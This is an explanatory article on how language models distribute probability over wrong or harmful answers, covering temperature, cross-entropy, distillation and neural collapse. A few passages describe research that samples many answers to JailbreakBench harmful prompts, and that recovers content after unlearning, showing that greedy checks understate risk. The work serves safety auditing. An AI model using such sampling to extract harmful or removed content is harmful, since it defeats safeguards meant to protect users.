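# What a model's probabilities on wrong answers reveal, and whether they can be audited or shaped for safety

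## How a model assigns probability to answers it does not give

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and a model's vocabulary usually holds between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. A chatbot writes by picking one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. The user normally doesn't see the probabilities of the tokens that weren't picked. An image classifier similarly computes a probability for every label in a fixed list.

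A model assigns probability to wrong answers as well as the right one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes these probabilities as a side effect of training the model to favour the right answer, but notes that they are far from uniform, which suggests they carry information. For example, a classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is many times more probable than mistaking it for a carrot. Some of the outputs a model does not choose are harmful, so safety researchers want to know how much probability the model gives them, whether anyone can measure it, and whether training can shift it to better outputs.

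Suppose a model is given the prompt "To clean the floor, add a capful of bleach to a bucket of", and only five tokens could follow. The correct answer, "water", has probability 0.90. "Ice" (0.06), "sand" (0.02) and "gravel" (0.015) are wrong but harmless. "Vinegar" (0.005) is dangerous, because mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine, a poisonous gas. The non-target probability, which is the total probability of the wrong answers, is 0.10. A real model would spread some of it over thousands of other tokens.

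### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a language model, the unembedding matrix, holds one row of numbers for each token. Multiplying a token's row with the model's internal summary of the text so far yields a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

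p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

In the bleach example, logits of 5.19, 2.48, 1.39, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 180, 12, 4, 3 and 1. These add up to 200, so "water" gets a probability of 180/200 = 0.90 and "vinegar" gets 1/200 = 0.005.

An exponential is always positive, so as long as the logits are finite, training can push the probability of "vinegar" down to one in a billion but never to exactly zero. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to all five logits would leave every probability unchanged. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) derives this from the formula. A token's probability can therefore change while its own logit stays the same. If the logit of "water" rises by 0.75, its exponential goes from 180 to about 380, the sum rises to 400, and the probability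 of "vinegar" drops to 0.0025.

Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 2 halves them, which is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. The exponentials become 13.42, 3.46, 2, 1.73 and 1, with a sum of 21.61.

| Next token | Kind | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
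| water | correct | 5.19 | 0.900 | 0.621 |
| ice | wrong, harmless | 2.48 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| sand | wrong, harmless | 1.39 | 0.020 | 0.093 |
| gravel | wrong, harmless | 1.10 | 0.015 | 0.080 |
| vinegar | harmful | 0 | 0.005 | 0.046 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the harmful token is now about nine times as probable. A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect. At 0.5, the probability of "vinegar" falls to about 0.00003. So a reported output probability, such as half a percent, is incomplete without the temperature.

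Deployed systems use different temperatures. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to a temperature of 1, while DeepSeek reports 0.6 for its web interface. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With a threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 1, only "water" and "ice" would remain in the example, and no user would get "vinegar" at this step. The model would still assign "vinegar" a probability of 0.005, so anyone who ran the same model without the cut-off could draw it.

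### Targets and losses

Training compares the model's probabilities with a target and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty, the loss. A hard target puts all the probability on one answer. If a training text continues with "water", the hard target is 1 for "water" and 0 for the other four. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the sum of each target probability times minus the logarithm of the model's probability. With this hard target, every term except the one for "water" is zero, so the loss is −ln 0.90 = 0.105. If the text had continued with "vinegar", the loss would have been −ln 0.005 = 5.30, about fifty times as large.

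A soft target is a full distribution over answers, usually the output of another model. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher produced the five numbers above, a student that copied them exactly would have a cross-entropy of 0.431, the lowest possible value. This minimum is above zero because the teacher gives probability to more than one answer.

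The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p is from a target q. It sums q × ln(q/p) over all the answers, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A second model might agree with the first on "water", "sand" and "gravel" but swap the probabilities of the other two answers, giving 0.06 to "vinegar" and 0.005 to "ice". The KL divergence between the two models is then 0.055 × ln 12 = 0.137 nats. With the first model as teacher, the second has a cross-entropy of 0.568 nats, the sum of the earlier 0.431 and this 0.137.

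Against the hard target "water", however, both models have the same loss, 0.105, even though one is twelve times as likely as the other to recommend making chlorine gas. The gradient of the loss, the direction in which training shifts the logits, does depend on how the remaining 0.10 of probability is divided among the other answers.

Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence generally changes when the two distributions are swapped. Aboulalaâ stresses the direction that ordinary training uses, from the data to the model. In that direction, the penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for a text that occurs in the data approaches zero. Training therefore strongly pushes the model to keep some probability on anything in its training data, including dangerous advice.

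### From one token to a whole answer

The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, write out the case of two tokens: the probability of the first given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first. Suppose a model gives "water" probability 0.90 and "vinegar" 0.005. If "and" follows either word with probability 0.60, and "mop" comes next with probability 0.50, then "water and mop" has probability 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.27, and "vinegar and mop" has 0.005 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.0015.

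Products like these shrink quickly as tokens are added. If each token has a probability of 0.8, the figure Keeling and Street use, a sequence of fifty tokens has a probability of about 0.000014. Any one long answer, even the best, is therefore improbable, and the probability of a single harmful string is a poor measure of risk. The total probability of all strings of a given kind is more informative. For example, the probabilities of all the strings that continue from "vinegar" add up to 0.005, however many there are.

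An answer can start with an unlikely token and still continue with likely ones. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) studied models after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. They found that once a model had produced the first token of the supposedly forgotten content, its probabilities for the following tokens were sharply concentrated on the rest of that content. In such a case, the answer is improbable almost entirely because of one early token, and a sample that includes that token will probably contain the rest of the answer too.

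Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token. On the bleach prompt, it gives "water" in all of a thousand runs, and would do the same whether "vinegar" had a probability of 0.0000001 or 0.09. A single random draw at temperature 1 is hardly better, since it has only a 1 in 200 chance of producing "vinegar". More draws make the rare token more likely to appear. The chance of at least one "vinegar" in n independent draws is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 27% for 64 draws and over 99% for 1,024.

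In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) gave three small open models a request from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 prompts asking for harmful behaviour, and sampled 1,024 answers from each model. A classifier scored the answers for toxicity. For every model, the sampled answers had a higher average score than the greedy answer.

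Reisizadeh and colleagues found the same problem a year later across a wider range of unlearning methods. One of their examples is a question about the bus to Hel, in Poland, whose route number changed from 666 to 669. After unlearning, one model's greedy answer was an irrelevant fragment about debris, which suggested that the unlearning had worked. Yet the most revealing of 64 samples began with "669", even at a temperature of 0.2, which strongly favours the top tokens. The greedy answer was therefore a poor guide to what the model could produce. However, a comparison model retrained without the material also produced 669 in one of its 64 samples. A number close to 666 is not hard to guess, and finding an answer somewhere in the distribution does not by itself prove that the model memorised it.

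Greedy decoding can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because the correct answer can be the most likely single answer even when the wrong answers are more likely in total. If the right answer has probability 0.30 and seven wrong ones have 0.10 each, greedy decoding always returns the right answer, but 70% of randomly sampled answers would be wrong. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes this effect in small models trained on text containing errors. At 12 million parameters, models whose training errors were random solved 46.7% of problems under greedy decoding, compared with 31.7% for models whose errors followed a coherent pattern. A probability-based measure showed no preference for the truth at that size.

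*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that greedy decoding does not guarantee the most probable answer overall. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 and its most probable successor has 0.3, while another first token has 0.4 and its most probable successor has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the token with probability 0.6 and produces a two-token answer with probability 0.18, although the other answer has probability 0.36.

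### Three things "belief" could mean

People who work with language models often talk about what a model believes, and its probabilities seem like an obvious place to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief, in the usual philosophical sense, as the attitude of taking something to be the case or regarding it as true. The 0.005 on "vinegar" may not be a belief in this sense, and it could be at least three things.

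The probability could be a forecast of text, meaning that about one in 200 passages that open like the prompt continue with "vinegar". The first and largest stage of training, on a huge body of existing writing, trains the model to make this kind of forecast. Aboulalaâ insists that such a number estimates how often a token occurs and is not a degree of belief in any proposition. The difference matters even in the toy example, because "vinegar" can begin either the bad advice or a warning, such as "vinegar and you will fill the room with chlorine". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, similarly distinguished knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

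The probability could also describe a disposition to say something. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, separates the bare model, which only maps text to probabilities, from the chatbot built around it, which produces sentences and so has behaviour. He finds talk of belief misleading for the bare model and more natural as the surrounding system gains ways to act and to check its words against the world. A disposition belongs to the whole system, including its sampling settings. The same model is nine times as likely to write "vinegar" at temperature 2, and a top-p cut-off may rule the word out entirely.

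Alternatively, the 0.005 could be a credence, the philosophers' term for a degree of confidence that a proposition is true. Here the proposition is that vinegar is the right thing to add. Keeling and Street see an initial obstacle in that the model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than propositions. Different wordings can express the same claim, so any confidence the model had in it would be split among "vinegar", "white vinegar" and "some vinegar".

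In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) show that these readings require different numbers, using the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A good forecast of text might put 0.75 on "heads", because people write "heads" more often than "tails". A system built to answer correctly as often as possible should say "heads" every time, which means a probability of 1. A credence about the coin should be 0.6. Each number can be right for its own purpose, and Wagner and Abend argue that much of what researchers report as overconfidence comes from mistaking one kind of probability for another. They prefer that the model state a probability in words, but grant that these stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the model is right.

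Temperature shows why it is hard to treat a model's output probabilities as credences. Raising it from 1 to 2 raises the probability of the vinegar answer from 0.5% to 4.6%, but it does not change the model's parameters, where any confidence the model has about vinegar presumably lies. Keeling and Street allow that a temperature of 1 with no cut-off may be a privileged setting, since it reproduces the distribution the model learned in training. They still find no account of why the frequencies of a model's answers at that setting should track its confidence that those answers are true.

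## What cross-entropy does and does not fix about wrong answers

### One training example

Cross-entropy with a hard target depends only on the target's probability, so if the target is "water", swapping the probabilities of "ice" and "vinegar" leaves the loss at −ln 0.90 = 0.105. The example holds no information about which mistake is worse or more common. Training on it still changes the probabilities of the wrong answers, and the gradient determines by how much.

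With the softmax formula written out, the loss is

loss = −(logit of the target) + ln(sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

If the logit of token j rises by a tiny amount, the second term rises by that amount times exp(logit of j) divided by the sum, which is the token's probability p_j. The first term changes only if j is the target. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of token j is therefore

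p_j − y_j

where y_j is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. In the first model the slopes are −0.10 for "water", 0.06 for "ice", 0.02 for "sand", 0.015 for "gravel" and 0.005 for "vinegar". So "water" goes up, and every wrong answer goes down in proportion to the probability it has now. In the swapped model the push against "vinegar" is 0.06, twelve times as strong.

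The more probable wrong answers fall faster, so the gaps between them narrow, but only slowly. Suppose training repeated this one example in very small steps and could adjust the five logits directly. "Ice" starts out twelve times as probable as "vinegar". By the time it was only twice as probable, the four wrong answers would have a combined probability of about 0.00006. This levelling is a by-product of the gradient, since the loss depends only on the probability of "water" and not on how the rest is divided among the wrong answers.

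*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) describes the same gradient in terms of reinforcement learning, where a model produces an output and training reinforces it according to a reward. Cross-entropy is equivalent to drawing one token from the model and giving it a reward of 1/p if it is the target, where p is the probability the model gave it, and zero otherwise. "Water" would get 1/0.90 = 1.11, while "ice" and "vinegar" would both get zero. The wrong answers lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one. Penalizing "vinegar" in particular requires a different loss, such as the unlikelihood loss.

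Wu and colleagues also trained models with one to twenty billion parameters using altered rewards. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, ended similarly low under every reward, but the output distributions differed a good deal in entropy, which measures how spread out they are. Models can therefore predict the actual next token about equally well and still distribute probability differently.

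An identity that Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, sets out makes the trade-off visible. For any set S of acceptable tokens that includes the target,

−ln p(target) = −ln p(S) − ln [p(target) / p(S)]

The first term is the penalty for putting probability outside the set, and the second is the loss the model would have if it chose only from the set. Kim applies this to computer code, where a program can determine which variable names are valid at a given point, and proposes training on the second term alone. But the identity holds for any set. If S contains everything except "vinegar", the two bleach models compare as follows.

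| Model | Probability of "vinegar" | Cost of "vinegar" | Loss within the set | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Swapped | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.043 | 0.105 |

The swapped model has a much larger loss for "vinegar", but its loss for "ice" is smaller by the same amount, so the total loss doesn't show the difference.

### Many examples of the same context

Cross-entropy constrains the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers, because training minimises the loss over a whole body of text, in which the same opening can have several continuations. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) gives an example from TinyStories, a set of machine-written children's stories. Over half of its sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those have a comma next.

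Suppose the bleach prompt occurs 1,000 times in the training data, followed by "water" 900 times, "ice" 60 times, "sand" 20 times, "gravel" 15 times and "vinegar" 5 times. The first model matches these frequencies, so the average losses are the same as with the earlier soft target, 0.431 for the first model and 0.568 for the swapped one. The swap still doesn't change the loss on the 900 "water" examples, but it adds far more loss across the 60 "ice" examples than it removes across the five "vinegar" examples.

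The gradient leads to the same result. Each of the five "vinegar" examples pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 0.995, and each of the other 995 pushes it down with a strength of 0.005. Both totals are 4.975, so the logit doesn't change. At any probability below 0.005, the total upward push would be larger and the logit would rise.

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, writes the average loss as the entropy of the data, which no model can change, plus the KL divergence from the data's frequencies to the model's probabilities. The KL divergence is zero only if the frequencies and probabilities match for every token. With unlimited data, the frequencies would equal the true conditional probabilities, so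 a flexible enough model that minimized the loss would get every ratio among its wrong answers right. It would also give dangerous advice the same probability that it has in the text.

### Contexts that occur only once

Actual training falls between these two cases, because the data are finite and most long contexts never recur. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, estimates that strings of 20 or more tokens seldom appear twice, except as part of a longer duplicated passage. Izzo studied the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These models process up to 2,048 tokens at a time, so about 99% of their training predictions have a context with only one recorded continuation. For such a context, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation all the probability. A model that reached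 the minimum for every context would be a lookup table, and its probabilities on wrong answers would be uninformative.

Trained models don't behave like this, since they use the same parameters in every context. In one of Izzo's examples, the string "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in Pythia's training data. The 12-billion-parameter model gave almost no probability to the token that followed it there. Its distribution was about as spread out as an even choice among 470 tokens. That is surely the better forecast, since the sentence could continue in many ways, and the model must have learned it from other contexts.

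To see how often the models match the counts, Izzo drew about 84,000 strings of varied length and frequency and measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The two bleach models are 0.055 apart. The distance was at most 0.0056 for a fifth of the strings, and the closest matches were mostly code templates and other boilerplate with one possible continuation.

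More troublingly, the fit was also poor for strings that occur over 10,000 times and have many real continuations. A fragment of Java code that appears 14,151 times had a distance of 0.79. Among frequent strings, the fit got worse as the actual continuations became more varied, with a rank correlation of 0.81 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The fit was somewhat better for longer strings. Sampling error can't explain much of this, given so many occurrences, so proper scoring did not in practice produce accurate probabilities in the contexts where the most probability is spread across alternatives. The Pythia models are small by current standards, and the two largest had faulty starting parameters, so the size of the error in a frontier model could be quite different.

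Any single model's probabilities on wrong answers also depend partly on chance in its training run. Izzo compared models that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data. At 70 million parameters, two such models were on average further from each other than from the counts. Larger models agreed more closely.

Thrampoulidis's mathematical analysis distinguishes wrong answers that follow a context at least once from those that never do. It covers a simplified case in which training adjusts only the unembedding matrix and the model has enough capacity to fit the data. For tokens that do occur, the gap between two logits settles at the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, which for "water" and "vinegar" in the 1,000 examples is ln(900/5) = 5.19. The logits of tokens that never occur keep falling relative to the rest without limit, as would happen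 to "vinegar" if no text continued the bleach prompt with it.

### The cost of a small harmful probability

That downward push is weak once the probability is small. A model's harmful mass on a prompt is the probability that a continuation it samples is harmful. Suppose harmful continuations never occur in the data, and a model matches the data perfectly except for a harmful mass of ε. The model then gives every other continuation 1 − ε times its probability in the data. This adds −ln(1 − ε) to the loss, which is almost exactly ε when ε is small.

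With ε = 0.0001, the extra loss is 0.0001 nats, less than a thousandth of the average increase from swapping "ice" and "vinegar". Over an answer of 500 tokens, that is 0.0000002 nats per token. Yet a million draws from the model would contain about 100 harmful answers. A reader could not distinguish this model from one with no harmful mass using an average loss reported to three or four decimal places.

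Including harmful continuations in the training data gives the model a target probability for them, but cross-entropy only weakly penalizes missing that target. If their true frequency is 0.0001, a model that assigns them a tenth of that probability has an extra loss of about 0.00014 nats, and one that assigns them ten times that probability has an extra loss of about 0.00067 nats.

Hinton and colleagues made a similar point about classifiers in 2015. They wrote that logits far below the average are "almost completely unconstrained" by the training loss and so could be very noisy, though they might also carry useful knowledge. If an answer never occurs, a high logit for it adds a lot to the loss, but once the logit is low, lowering it further barely reduces the loss. Removing "vinegar" altogether would cut the loss on a "water" example from 0.105 to 0.100, which is the most that lowering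 its logit could achieve.

*Stop Jostling* (Turumtaev, 2025) shows that the small pushes do add up over a large vocabulary. Turumtaev trained a tiny model to predict the next character of Shakespeare's plays, and in some runs switched off the push against any character whose probability was well below the target's. This was meant to protect rare characters, whose parameters otherwise change mostly in response to contexts where they don't belong. In one of the strictest settings, the model's top guess was right slightly more often than with ordinary training (53.0% against 51.9%), but its perplexity on the main text was 9.3 rather than 5.0, because probability had built up on a long tail of irrelevant characters. Lowering the temperature to 0.48 brought the perplexity back to 5.1. Ordinary cross-entropy evidently does limit the probability in this tail, and the accuracy of the top guess is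 a poor test of whether it has.

### Why the probability never reaches zero

Thrampoulidis points out that softmax cannot give any token a probability of exactly zero, so the training loss stays above its theoretical minimum whenever some token never follows some context. The loss can approach that minimum only as the model's weights grow without limit. Lowering the probability of "vinegar" from 0.005 to one in a billion would require its logit to fall by about 15 relative to the others, and the gradient that lowers the logit shrinks along with the probability.

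The output layer also limits which probabilities a model can produce. A vocabulary can have over 100,000 tokens, but the hidden state, the model's internal summary of the text, usually has only a few thousand numbers. All the logits come from multiplying the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, so they cannot vary independently. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context if the true log-probabilities are too complex for the hidden state to represent, meaning that the rank of their matrix exceeds the hidden size by more than one.

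*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution* (2023) illustrates the problem with the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose rows in the unembedding matrix tend to form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man", so the probabilities of the two pairs have the same product. The model then could not give 0.45 each to "king" and "woman", because their product would be about 0.2, while splitting the remaining 0.10 between "queen" and "man" gives a product of at most 0.0025. A wrong answer may therefore get some of its probability from how its row relates to the rows of other tokens, rather than from support in the text.

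This restriction, the softmax bottleneck, mainly affects less likely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a hidden state of two numbers is enough to give the most probable token its correct probability. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the result to fairly large sets of top tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) argues that the bottleneck is one reason models give probability to tokens that should have none, and that cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling works well partly because it hides these errors.

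It is less clear how much the bottleneck limits real models. Izzo fitted the counts for the 84,000 strings using an unrestricted set of hidden states of 2,560 numbers each, the size used in a mid-sized Pythia model. These fitted the counts far better than any trained Pythia model did, so on this sample the output layer could have produced much more accurate probabilities than it did after training. We don't know whether the same would hold over the hundreds of billions of predictions in a full training run.

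Kim's experiment also suggests that training is a large part of the difficulty. The task was to predict which of 12 valid variable names comes next, out of 61 in total. In theory, a hidden state of 11 numbers is enough to get the relative probabilities of the valid names right, and 24 are needed to suppress the invalid ones as well. Models trained with ordinary cross-entropy had more than this theoretical minimum but still had an excess loss of 0.18 nats with 32 numbers and 0.05 with 64.

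Godey and Artzi offer one explanation. The gradient p_j − y_j has one number for every token, but the layers below the output layer receive only a compressed version with as many numbers as the hidden state. In five families of open models, this compression removed 95–99% of the gradient's magnitude. The signal for the correct token kept its direction, while the part concerning improbable tokens became noisier. Most of the network therefore gets feedback about improbable tokens that is noisy as well as weak.

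### Neural collapse

Very long training on hard targets can erase the differences among wrong answers. In image classifiers trained well past the point where they make no errors, the internal representations of all images with the same label converge on a single point, an effect called neural collapse. The points for different labels end up equally far from one another, and the rows of the output layer line up with them. A picture of a car then gets the same logit for "truck" as for "dog", so the wrong answers share the remaining probability equally. In the bleach example, a non-target probability of 0.10 would be split into 0.025 for each wrong answer, whether harmless or poisonous, though in practice the total would also shrink towards zero.

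Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, followed this process in small language models trained on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input names a shade and a type of shape, and the label is a combination such as "red circle". The labels don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star. Even so, after about 30 passes through the data, the models' representations grouped the inputs by shared colour and shape. By 10,000 passes, this grouping had faded and the representations were moving towards equal spacing. The largest models showed both stages most clearly. On this account, the similarity information in wrong answers comes from how networks learn, and enough further training on hard targets removes it.

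Language models are unlikely to reach full collapse. Wu and Papyan list four conditions for it: no more labels than the hidden size plus one, equally common labels, no ambiguous inputs, and training until the loss approaches zero. Next-word prediction meets none of them. They trained 230 small models, with up to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories. Larger size and longer training brought some features of collapse, such as tighter clusters for each next token, but the clusters did not become equally spaced. As the models grew, the remaining overlap seemed to concentrate in particular pairs of tokens.

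Most long contexts in a language model's training text have a single recorded continuation, which resembles the hard-target setting that Zhao and colleagues studied. But they trained their models on the same examples thousands of times, whereas a language model typically trains on most of its text about once. They leave open whether the same rise and fall occurs in that case.

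## What distillation shows that wrong answers contain

Neural collapse erases the differences among wrong answers, which matters only if those differences are useful. The main evidence that they are comes from distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's whole probability distribution. If that student does better than one trained on the correct answers alone, something in the distribution must have helped. Hinton called this "dark knowledge", meaning the information in the relative probabilities of wrong answers. Later experiments have traced part of the benefit to other causes.

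### How distillation works

Distillation starts from a trained teacher, which can be one large model or an ensemble of models whose predictions are averaged. For each training example, the teacher computes logits, and a softmax at some temperature T converts them into a probability distribution called the soft target. The student converts its own logits for that example in the same way, at the same temperature. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

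Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature because a confident teacher's probabilities on wrong answers otherwise have almost no effect on the student's training. In their example, one handwritten 2 has a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, while for another 2 these are reversed. The ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but such small probabilities barely change the cross-entropy. At a temperature of 20, "3" becomes half as probable as "2" for the first image, and "7" becomes about a third as probable as "2". Swapping the probabilities of "3" and "7" then raises the student's loss noticeably.

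Where correct labels exist, Hinton and colleagues add a second loss, the ordinary cross-entropy with the hard target at a temperature of 1. They usually got the best results by giving this second loss a much lower weight. To keep the balance between the two losses steady when the temperature changes, they multiply the soft loss by T². The reason lies in its gradient. If p_i and q_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities for answer i at temperature T, the slope of the soft loss with respect to the student's logit is

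(q_i − p_i) / T

The division by T comes from dividing the logits. The difference q_i − p_i also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, because a high temperature flattens both distributions. The whole gradient therefore shrinks as 1/T², and the factor of T² cancels this.

At very high temperatures the formula becomes simpler. For a small number x, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. Suppose there are N possible answers, the student's logits are z_i and the teacher's are v_i, and both sets average zero on every example. Then

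(q_i − p_i) / T ≈ (z_i − v_i) / (N T²)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient of ½(z_i − v_i)². Distillation at a high temperature therefore amounts to matching logits by least squares, which Rich Caruana and collaborators had done earlier. A gap of a given size between the two models' logits then counts equally for every answer, however improbable.

If the first model in the bleach example is the teacher and the swapped model is the student, the student gives "vinegar" a probability of 0.06, while the teacher gives it 0.005. With the factor of T² included, the downward push on the student's "vinegar" logit is 0.055 at a temperature of 1, 0.23 at 2 and 0.48 at 20. "Water" gets no push at any temperature because both models give it the same probability, so all of the training signal comes from the wrong answers.

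### A digit the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their teacher, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, made 67 test errors. A smaller student network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained only on hard targets, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The teacher had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, but the student had not, so Hinton and colleagues concluded that the soft targets had transferred some of what the teacher learned from the shifts.

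That comparison can't show which part of the soft targets helped. The network with 146 errors was trained without regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, so almost any form of regularisation might have improved it.

A second experiment provides much stronger evidence. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still got 877 of the 1,010 test 3s right. Most of its mistakes on 3s came from a bias that was too low. The bias is a constant that the output layer adds to a digit's logit for every image. Raising the bias for 3 by 3.5 brought the student's accuracy on the test 3s to 98.6%. They chose 3.5 because it worked best on the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the student can't learn what a 3 looks like from a constant. Another student, which saw only 7s and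 8s in training, had an error rate of 47.3% over all ten digits, which fell to 13.2% after a similar correction to two biases.

The student can only have learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits. A target that gives every wrong answer the same probability doesn't contain this information.

Not all of the distribution was equally useful. Students with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while students with only 30 did clearly best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. Lower temperatures give less weight to the most negative logits, so Hinton and colleagues inferred that ignoring these logits can help. That fits their suspicion that such logits are partly noise. But the same pattern would appear if the logits held real information that a tiny network was too small to learn along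 with everything else.

### Shuffling the wrong answers

*Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) tested the dark-knowledge explanation by destroying parts of the teacher's output. The students had the same architecture as their teachers, so compression played no role. Both were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

Distillation might work by giving clear examples more weight than ambiguous ones, in which case the division of probability among wrong answers might be irrelevant. The gradient on the correct answer's logit is q − 1 with a hard target and q − p with a soft target, where q and p are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that answer. When the teacher is unsure, p is low, so the example has less effect on the student.

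Their first treatment, Confidence Weighted by Teacher Max (CWTM), keeps only this weighting. The student trains on hard targets, and each example counts in proportion to the teacher's highest probability. The second, Dark Knowledge with Permuted Predictions (DKPP), keeps the teacher's top probability in place and randomly shuffles the others among the remaining classes. In the bleach example, "water" would keep its 0.90, but the 0.06 for "ice" might go to "vinegar" or "gravel". The distribution is as spread out as before but no longer indicates which answers resemble each other.

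| Network | Teacher's error (%) | Full distillation | DKPP | CWTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

On average, full distillation lowered the error by 0.99 percentage points, shuffled targets by 0.38 and confidence weights (CWTM) by 0.11. Over a third of the benefit therefore remained when the probabilities on wrong answers were shuffled, but little remained when they were removed. Furlanello and colleagues count three of the four networks as improved under CWTM, but in their figures one of those three only matches its teacher.

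These differences are small compared with the random variation between training runs. Furlanello and colleagues trained a second set of fully distilled students from different random starting points, and the smallest network's error was 17.61% instead of 16.95%. That gap is larger than the effect of either treatment on the same network.

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020) repeated both treatments in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, with five runs of each, and added controls. They distilled a ten-layer teacher with 90.04% accuracy into students with eight and six layers, using CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. One control shuffled the confidence weights among the examples in a batch, and another drew the weights at random.

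| Training | Eight-layer student's accuracy (%) | Six-layer student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 86.86 | 85.18 |
| Full distillation | 88.48 | 86.55 |
| DKPP | 87.73 | 86.30 |
| CWTM | 87.03 | 85.65 |
| CWTM, shuffled weights | 87.41 | 85.74 |
| CWTM, random weights | 87.22 | 85.25 |

Shuffled weights did at least as well as the real ones, so the teacher's confidence in particular examples did not explain the benefit. This is strong evidence against the weighting account. When the probabilities on wrong answers were shuffled instead, one student kept 54% of the benefit and the other kept 82%. Matching those probabilities to the right classes added the remaining 0.75 and 0.25 points, and the second gain is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

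### Label smoothing and regularisation

Scrambled probabilities can help because any target below 1 for the correct answer keeps training from raising that answer's logit indefinitely. Label smoothing has the same effect without a teacher, by giving the correct answer a fixed probability, often 0.9, and dividing the rest evenly among the wrong answers. On the bleach prompt, this would be the same even split as under neural collapse. Such a target holds no information about which mistakes are plausible, so any improvement it brings comes from softening the target alone.

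In Gu and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing, which gave the correct answer 0.9 and divided the other 0.1 evenly among the wrong answers, raised the accuracy of a 14-layer network from 90.26% to 90.52%. Accuracy rose to 91.21% when they kept the 0.9 but divided the 0.1 according to how similar the classes were, measured by which parts of the image the network relied on for each class. The second method differs in a few other ways, including a first stage of training on hard targets, but the comparison suggests that how the 0.1 is divided matters.

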